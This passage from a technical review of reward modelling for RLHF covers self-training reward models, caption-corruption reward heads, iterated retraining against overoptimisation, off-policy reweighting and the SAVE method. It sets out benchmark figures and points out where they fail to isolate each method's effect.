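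Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 400,000 pairs. On RewardBench, the scalar model averaged 74.1% and the generative model 80.0%. Label smoothing alone raised the generative model to 80.7%, and adding the pre-training stage raised it to 85.1%. They simulated unlabelled data by hiding the labels in a labelled dataset, so extra text probably doesn't explain the gain.

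A second experiment varied the subject of the pre-training data. Each pre-trained model was trained on 100,000 unlabelled pairs and then on 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries.

| Unlabelled pairs | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| General, without summaries | 67.4% |
| General, with some summaries | 71.6% |
| Summaries only | 74.7% |

Data from other subjects helped a great deal, though less than data from the target subject. Wang and colleagues also report that GRAM reached 75.6% with 3,000 labelled summary pairs, close to the 77.8% of a model trained on 92,000. GRAM had already trained on general preference labels in that test, so unlabelled data does not fully explain why it needed fewer labelled summary pairs.

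In best-of-N tests with up to 244 samples, a separate reward model trained on other preference data rated the responses that GRAM and the baselines chose. Its ratings of the baselines' choices fell once the KL divergence passed 3 (about 54 samples), a sign of overoptimisation, which GRAM reduced.

### Labels that the reward model writes itself

A successor, GRAM-R² (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026), is trained to write its reasons before its verdict. Few datasets contain written reasons, so the researchers trained a separate "preference-proving" model on 40,500 pairs for which people had explained their choices. Given a pair and its label, this model writes an argument for the label. The researchers used it to generate arguments for a million labelled pairs, then trained GRAM-R² on the pairs and arguments.

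Unlabelled data came next, in three rounds of 500,000 pairs:

1. GRAM-R² predicts which response is better, several times for each pair.
2. A majority vote sets the label, and the researchers discard pairs with low confidence.
3. The preference-proving model writes an argument for each label.
4. GRAM-R² trains again on the enlarged dataset.

To choose among several arguments z for the same label, the researchers compute

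score = −log π(z | pair, label) / log π(z)

An argument scores higher if it is much more probable given the pair than without it. For example, an argument with a log-probability of −50 given the pair and −100 without it scores −0.5, while a stock phrase with log-probabilities of −90 and −100 scores −0.9.

Majority voting reduces random errors but reinforces systematic ones. If each of five independent predictions is right with probability 0.6, the majority is right 68% of the time, but if the model's bias on that kind of pair lowers the probability to 0.4, the majority is right only 32% of the time. When the majority is wrong, the preference-proving model writes a convincing argument for the wrong label.

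With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GRAM-R² was 85.7% accurate on RM-Bench, compared with 79.2% for a generative reward model trained on the same labelled preferences and 76.0% for a scalar one. (The headline gains of 6.9 and 10.1 points were measured using a vote over 16 verdicts.) GRAM-R² also used the written arguments and a final round of fine-tuning on the human explanations, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the unlabelled data. Wang and colleagues report that accuracy rose most up to 1.5 million training examples, which include labelled pairs. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024) had already trained reward models on their own confident predictions, although Wang and colleagues describe their work as the first to apply self-training to reward models.

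### Preferring a caption to a corrupted copy

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to models that take images as input in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*. They take a caption from the web as the chosen response and corrupt it to make the rejected one. "Two brown horses beside a red fence" might become "two brown horses beside a blue fence". Other corruptions reorder the sentences, attach the end of a different caption, or substitute the caption of another image.

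The reward model is a linear head on a frozen vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, and reads the average hidden state of the response at an intermediate layer. In the 2-billion-parameter version, only 2,048 weights are trained. With s⁺ and s⁻ as the scores of an original and a corrupted caption, the loss is

loss = −log σ( 0.1 · (s⁺ − s⁻) )

averaged over every combination of an original and a corrupted caption in a small batch. Human preference labels played one part, since the researchers used a labelled benchmark to choose the layer. That choice was worth 5.8 points on the 4-billion-parameter model. With a 32-billion-parameter backbone, the head was right on 72.4% of VL-RewardBench, against 65.8% for GPT-4o. On another benchmark, MMRB2, the same backbone did better when it simply wrote verdicts (64.6% against 59.9%).

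For pairs from different images, Li and colleagues prove that the ideal score is

s = 10 · log( P(caption among originals) / P(caption among corruptions) ) + constant

with both probabilities taken for the same image and prompt. The score measures how unlike a corruption the caption looks, so the choice of corruptions decides what the reward model rewards.

The researchers ranked the corrupted captions by how much the edit lowered their similarity to the image, as measured by CLIP, an older vision-language model. They trained one head on the 15,000 pairs with the smallest drops and another on the 15,000 with the largest. The heads were almost tied on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, at 59.7% and 60.3%, so a team choosing by that benchmark would have had no reason to prefer either. But the second head was better at judging hallucinations, which are descriptions of things not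 in the image, scoring 78.4% against 72.0%. The first was better on reasoning, with 63.4% against 56.8%.

Neither kind of accuracy predicted how useful a head would be for best-of-N. Using the heads trained on corruptions to pick from 16 captions did not reduce hallucinations. The researchers therefore trained a head on the policy's own captions and answers, using automatic checks to label 3,462 pairs. Picking with this head cut the share of captions that mention an absent object by 5.1 points, compared with the policy's most likely caption. The same kind of check supplied the training labels and measured the result, so the gain may not extend to other errors.

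The retrained head was worse at judging other models' responses, and its accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9% to 61.5%. The paper's abstract says that scores fell on every reward benchmark, but the detailed results show a rise from 53.3% to 53.9% on the reasoning part of MMRB2.

Li and colleagues also used DPO to train the 2-billion-parameter policy on pairs of its own responses, but the results don't show that a reward model that was better at selection produced a better policy. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 44.6% to 41.4% with automatically checked pairs, and to 41.2% with pairs labelled at random. Training on pairs picked by a head trained on corruptions lowered it to 39.0%, but also shortened the captions by 7%.

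### When telling sources apart fails to teach quality

POLAR and the caption heads both assume that a model that learns where a text came from, or whether it was corrupted, also learns something about how good the text is. This assumption failed when Li and colleagues trained a head to prefer human captions to the policy's captions of the same images. The head was right on 36.0% of Multimodal RewardBench, where chance is 50%, and the captions it picked had more hallucinations than randomly chosen ones. It had learned to recognise human writing, but models wrote both responses in each of the benchmark's pairs. In Askell and colleagues' work on HellaSwag, the same cue could only help, because models wrote the wrong answers.

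POLAR has no fixed preference for one author, because it favors whichever response is closer to the reference. Suppose half the models in a large pool answer a question correctly 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, and that answers differ only in being right or wrong. If the reference is right, the ideal pre-trained score is 1.02 higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. If the reference is wrong, a weak model probably wrote it, and the score is 1.16 higher for a wrong answer than for a right one. Fine-tuning on human rankings always uses the best of three responses as the reference, so the model gets little training on bad references.

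Training a reward model to prefer original captions over corrupted ones works only if the originals are usually correct. In a simplified example from Li and colleagues, a share η of the original captions is correct, and each edit turns a correct caption into an incorrect one or the reverse. The ideal reward for a correct caption then exceeds that for an incorrect one by ln(η/(1 − η)). This gap is 1.39 when η = 0.8 but −0.41 when η = 0.4, in which case the model learns to score incorrect captions higher.

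Even when the original captions are accurate, the head can learn unintended features from the edits. Two thirds of the corrupted captions were as long as their originals, yet scores tended to fall with length on the 2-billion-parameter backbone and rise with length on the 8-billion-parameter one. On a length-sensitive part of Multimodal RewardBench, the smaller model scored 99.8% and the larger one 18.7%.

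The policy's mistakes may also differ from the corruptions. When the researchers added edited copies to the policy's captions, every scorer ranked an original above its one-edit copy at least 93% of the time, but the same scorers could not identify the most truthful of 16 captions that the policy wrote.

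## Updating the reward model as the policy changes

Researchers usually measure a reward model's accuracy and calibration once, before reinforcement learning begins. Training then moves the policy towards responses that were rare or missing in the test data, a change called distribution shift. The policy's responses also tend to become better and more alike, which makes them harder to rank.

A small example shows the difference between the two problems. Suppose the score gap for each pair is the true gap plus a normally distributed error with mean zero, and every label is correct. Accuracy is then Φ(true gap / standard deviation of the error), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

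| Pairs | True gap | Standard deviation of error | Accuracy | Average size of score gap | Confidence that gap implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pairs, before and after policy training | 1 | 1 | 84% | 1.17 | 76% |
| New pairs, closely matched | 0.25 | 1 | 60% | 0.82 | 69% |
| New pairs, closely matched and unfamiliar | 0.25 | 2 | 55% | 1.61 | 83% |

A fixed reward model always gets the same result on the old pairs, so repeating the old test gives no new information. The model goes from slightly underconfident on the old pairs to badly overconfident on the new ones. Retraining on new pairs can reduce the model's error, but it can't widen the true gap between the responses. If retraining cuts the standard deviation of the error from 2 to 0.5, accuracy on the new pairs rises to 69%, still well below 84%.

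### Weekly retraining on fresh comparisons

Bai and colleagues saw this pattern in 2022. They measured accuracy on test pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and it fell as they raised the threshold. They gave three reasons: good responses take more skill to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two high-scoring responses usually have similar scores. More data directly addresses only the shortage of good responses in the training data.

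"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" (Bai et al., 2022) also reports a test of how long a reward model stays reliable under optimisation. The researchers split their comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimised policies against the first while scoring them with the second. The scores agreed for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first reward model scored the policies higher than the second did, which suggests that the policies were exploiting errors specific to the first. Larger reward models were more robust. The test needs no new human judgements, but it misses errors that both reward models learned.

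Their remedy was to collect comparisons from the improving policy:

1. Train the best policy available and have crowdworkers compare its responses.
2. Add the new comparisons to the old ones and train a new reward model from scratch.
3. Train a new policy against it, and repeat.

They did this roughly weekly for about five weeks. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's outputs less varied, so they deployed several versions at once. The final reward model was 74% accurate on pairs from the original language model, 70% on pairs from best-of-N sampling, and 67% on pairs from the RLHF policies, even though its training data included all three kinds.

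Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policies to earlier ones, but the later run also had about 20% more comparisons and better training settings. To remove both advantages, the researchers ran a controlled experiment. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 pairs from the original model and another on an equally large mixture, with about 15,000 pairs from each of the three sources. They then trained a policy against each reward model with identical settings, using only helpfulness data. Crowdworkers preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on the mixture.

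The extra quality therefore didn't come from a larger dataset. But the experiment doesn't isolate the value of the RLHF policies' responses, because a third of the mixture came from best-of-N sampling. Each run also took some of its reinforcement learning prompts from its own comparisons, so the prompts differed between runs.

Even the retrained reward model overestimated how much crowdworkers would like the policies. Much of the discrepancy arose because during training the policy wrote only the last reply in a conversation that other models had written, whereas in the crowdworkers' tests the competing policies had written the earlier replies too.

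### What repeated retraining achieves

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied the same loop with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. Each of the four rounds added preferences on 1,000 prompts, and most results are averages over eight runs.

In the first round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that divergence in every version that restarted each policy from the supervised model, even when the reward model trained only on the newest pairs. Fresh data therefore helped without a larger dataset, though keeping all the old pairs worked better. Gains became small after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained.

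Restarting the policy was important because a better reward model doesn't necessarily repair a policy that an earlier one has damaged. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous policy instead, overoptimised policies rarely recovered, and the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

Restarting everything is expensive, so in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. In earlier attempts at such continuous training, performance had improved at first and then collapsed. They prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the signal each response receives in the policy update. If the reward model gives response A a 70% chance of beating B, A normally receives a signal of +0.2, which makes it more likely, and B receives −0.2, which makes it less likely.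 With a constant of 0.05, the signals become +0.25 and −0.15.

The researchers also chose which pairs to label. The policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and 100 small heads on the reward model predicted the winner of every possible pair. The annotator labeled the pair on which the heads disagreed most. With a 9-billion-parameter policy, fewer than 20,000 labels matched the result of 200,000 labels on responses from the starting policy. The paper's projected thousandfold saving at a million labels is an extrapolation. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro both supplied the labels and judged the policies, so the experiment doesn't show how large the saving would be with human annotators.

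### Reweighting the old pairs

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model without new labels. They give each existing pair the weight

w = [ π(chosen) · π(rejected) ] / [ π₁(chosen) · π₁(rejected) ]

where π is the current policy and π₁ is the supervised model that wrote the pairs. If the chosen response has become twice as probable and the rejected one three times as probable, the pair counts six times. On average, the weighted loss on old pairs equals the ordinary loss on freshly labelled pairs from the current policy.

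Like other loss weights, these matter most when the reward model can't fit every preference pair. In that case, they shift its errors from responses the current policy writes to other responses.

Training alternates between the two models:

1. Train the reward model on the original pairs and run PPO for 100,000 samples.
2. Compute the weights and retrain the reward model on the same pairs.
3. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, reset PPO's value function, and continue.

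The weights can vary enormously, because they multiply the changes at every token. If two 50-token responses have each become 10% more probable per token, their pair gets a weight of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. A few such pairs would dominate the loss. The researchers therefore replace w with

( w / (0.9 + 0.1·w) )^0.001

which reduces 13,800 to 1.002. At the other extreme, a pair whose 100 tokens have each become only 37% as probable keeps a weight of 0.90. This solves the variance problem by making the weights almost equal, so it also removes most of the correction.

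The trained policies nonetheless improved. The table shows how often a gold reward model scored their responses higher than reference answers. The first row is an average of three runs, and each of the other rows shows a single run.

| Task and policy | Ordinary RLHF | Three stages with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
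| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Short chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Short chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The largest gain is partly due to a weak baseline, since DPO reached 64.8% with the same 2.8-billion-parameter model. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold reward model as both labeller and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

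An ablation suggests that most of the improvement came from moving the KL reference. In a single run on summaries, ordinary PPO reached 59.6%. Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three, so moving the reference accounts for about two thirds of the total gain. The rest could come from the weights or from training a second reward model, which will make somewhat different mistakes. Retraining the reward model with equal weights would separate these two explanations, but the ablation doesn't include that test.

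The clearest support for the theory comes from a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model with only four hidden units. Ackermann and colleagues used the raw weights there, and the policy came close to the optimum in three stages, while ordinary PPO stalled.

### Learning from the policy's own responses

SAVE, from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, trains the reward model on new responses but takes the labels from the reward model's own scores. It starts with a finished reward model and adds a value head, which reads only the prompt and predicts the average score V of the policy's responses. Each training step then works as follows:

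1. The policy writes 16 responses to a prompt, and the reward model gives each a score r.
2. Responses with r above V count as good and the rest as bad. Responses too close to V are left out.
3. If only one group remains, the reward model skips the prompt. Otherwise an update pushes the good responses' scores above V and the bad ones' below it.
4. The value head trains towards the average score of all 16 responses.
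5. The policy trains on the updated scores.

If there is one good response, it contributes −log σ(r − V) to the loss, the Bradley–Terry loss with V in place of the rejected response's score.

Two of these steps limit the effect of unreliable labels. At first, a response has to score at least 1.10 above or below V to count. This threshold shrinks to zero halfway through the run, so it filters nothing out in the second half. The comparison with V also avoids false contrasts. In one example, two equally correct answers, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", scored 7.47 and 7.72, and V was 5.38. SAVE treats both as good because both score above V. Labelling the highest-scoring response chosen and the lowest rejected would teach the reward model to prefer the second phrase.

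When a prompt has several good responses, the loss also pulls their scores together. With only two good responses, the gradient would raise the lower score and slightly reduce the higher one. This is right for equivalent responses, but it could erase real differences between strong ones, which are the hardest to rank.

Neither safeguard catches a confident mistake. If the reward model wrongly scores a padded answer 3 points above V, the answer passes the filter, its loss is only 0.05, and the update pushes its score higher. The paper's theory assumes that the loss rises with the reward model's true error, which is doubtful when the labels come from its own scores.

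The table gives average accuracy over six reward model benchmarks, with responses from two different policies.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5 3B policy | Qwen3 4B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| More training on existing preference data | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Highest-scoring response against lowest | 76.0 | 76.1 |
| Group average in place of V | 69.0 | 68.6 |
| SAVE with a frozen policy | 76.4 | 76.5 |
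| SAVE | 76.7 | 77.3 |

With GRPO, SAVE gained 0.7 to 1.3 points over the frozen model, but only 0.3 to 0.9 over continued offline training. With two other reinforcement learning algorithms, it scored between 76.4 and 76.8, hardly better than offline training. The group average probably did poorly because some responses always score above it and others below, even when all 16 are equally good.

With the Qwen3 policy, GRPO against the frozen reward model lowered the Arena-Hard win rate from 31.9% to 30.2%, while SAVE raised it to 33.5%. A fresh policy trained with the finished SAVE reward model reached 33.9%. For the smaller policy, SAVE produced a higher length-adjusted AlpacaEval score than the frozen reward model (17.9% versus 16.3%) but a lower unadjusted score (21.6% versus 24.4%). Language models judged the responses in all of these evaluations. Wang and colleagues did not train a policy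 with the reward model that had extra offline training, so these results don't show that the policy's own responses were a better source of data.

Other ways of updating the reward model during training have had different results. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the policy's current hidden states into the reward model, and reached 32.6% in the same Arena-Hard comparison. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) reports that simple online updates drove a reward model's accuracy towards chance and produced a worse policy than a frozen reward model did, but that balancing the updates prevented the collapse. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a safer source of labels for a model that scores written critiques. Each round updates this model on a subset of the data with human feedback, then uses it to score the rest.

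### Costs and assumptions

| Method | New labels | Extra cost | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic retraining | Every round | Labels, plus a new reward model and policy each round | People can still judge the policy's responses |
| Continuous updates with chosen queries | Throughout training, but fewer | 16 samples per prompt and under 5% more reward model parameters | Labels arrive while training runs, and disagreement between heads identifies useful pairs |
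| Reweighting old pairs | None | 19% more time (653 minutes against 549) | The old pairs resemble some current responses, and their original probabilities are known |
| SAVE | None | 12% more time (29 hours against 26) and 24% more peak memory | The reward model already ranks most current responses correctly |

Reweighting is unsuitable for many public datasets because they mix responses from unknown models and people. SAVE works with any starting reward model, but its assumption becomes less plausible as the policy moves further from the original training data. Neither paper compares its method with retraining on fresh labels. Ackermann and colleagues could easily have generated such labels with their gold model, and the comparison would have shown how much of the labels' benefit reweighting can recover.
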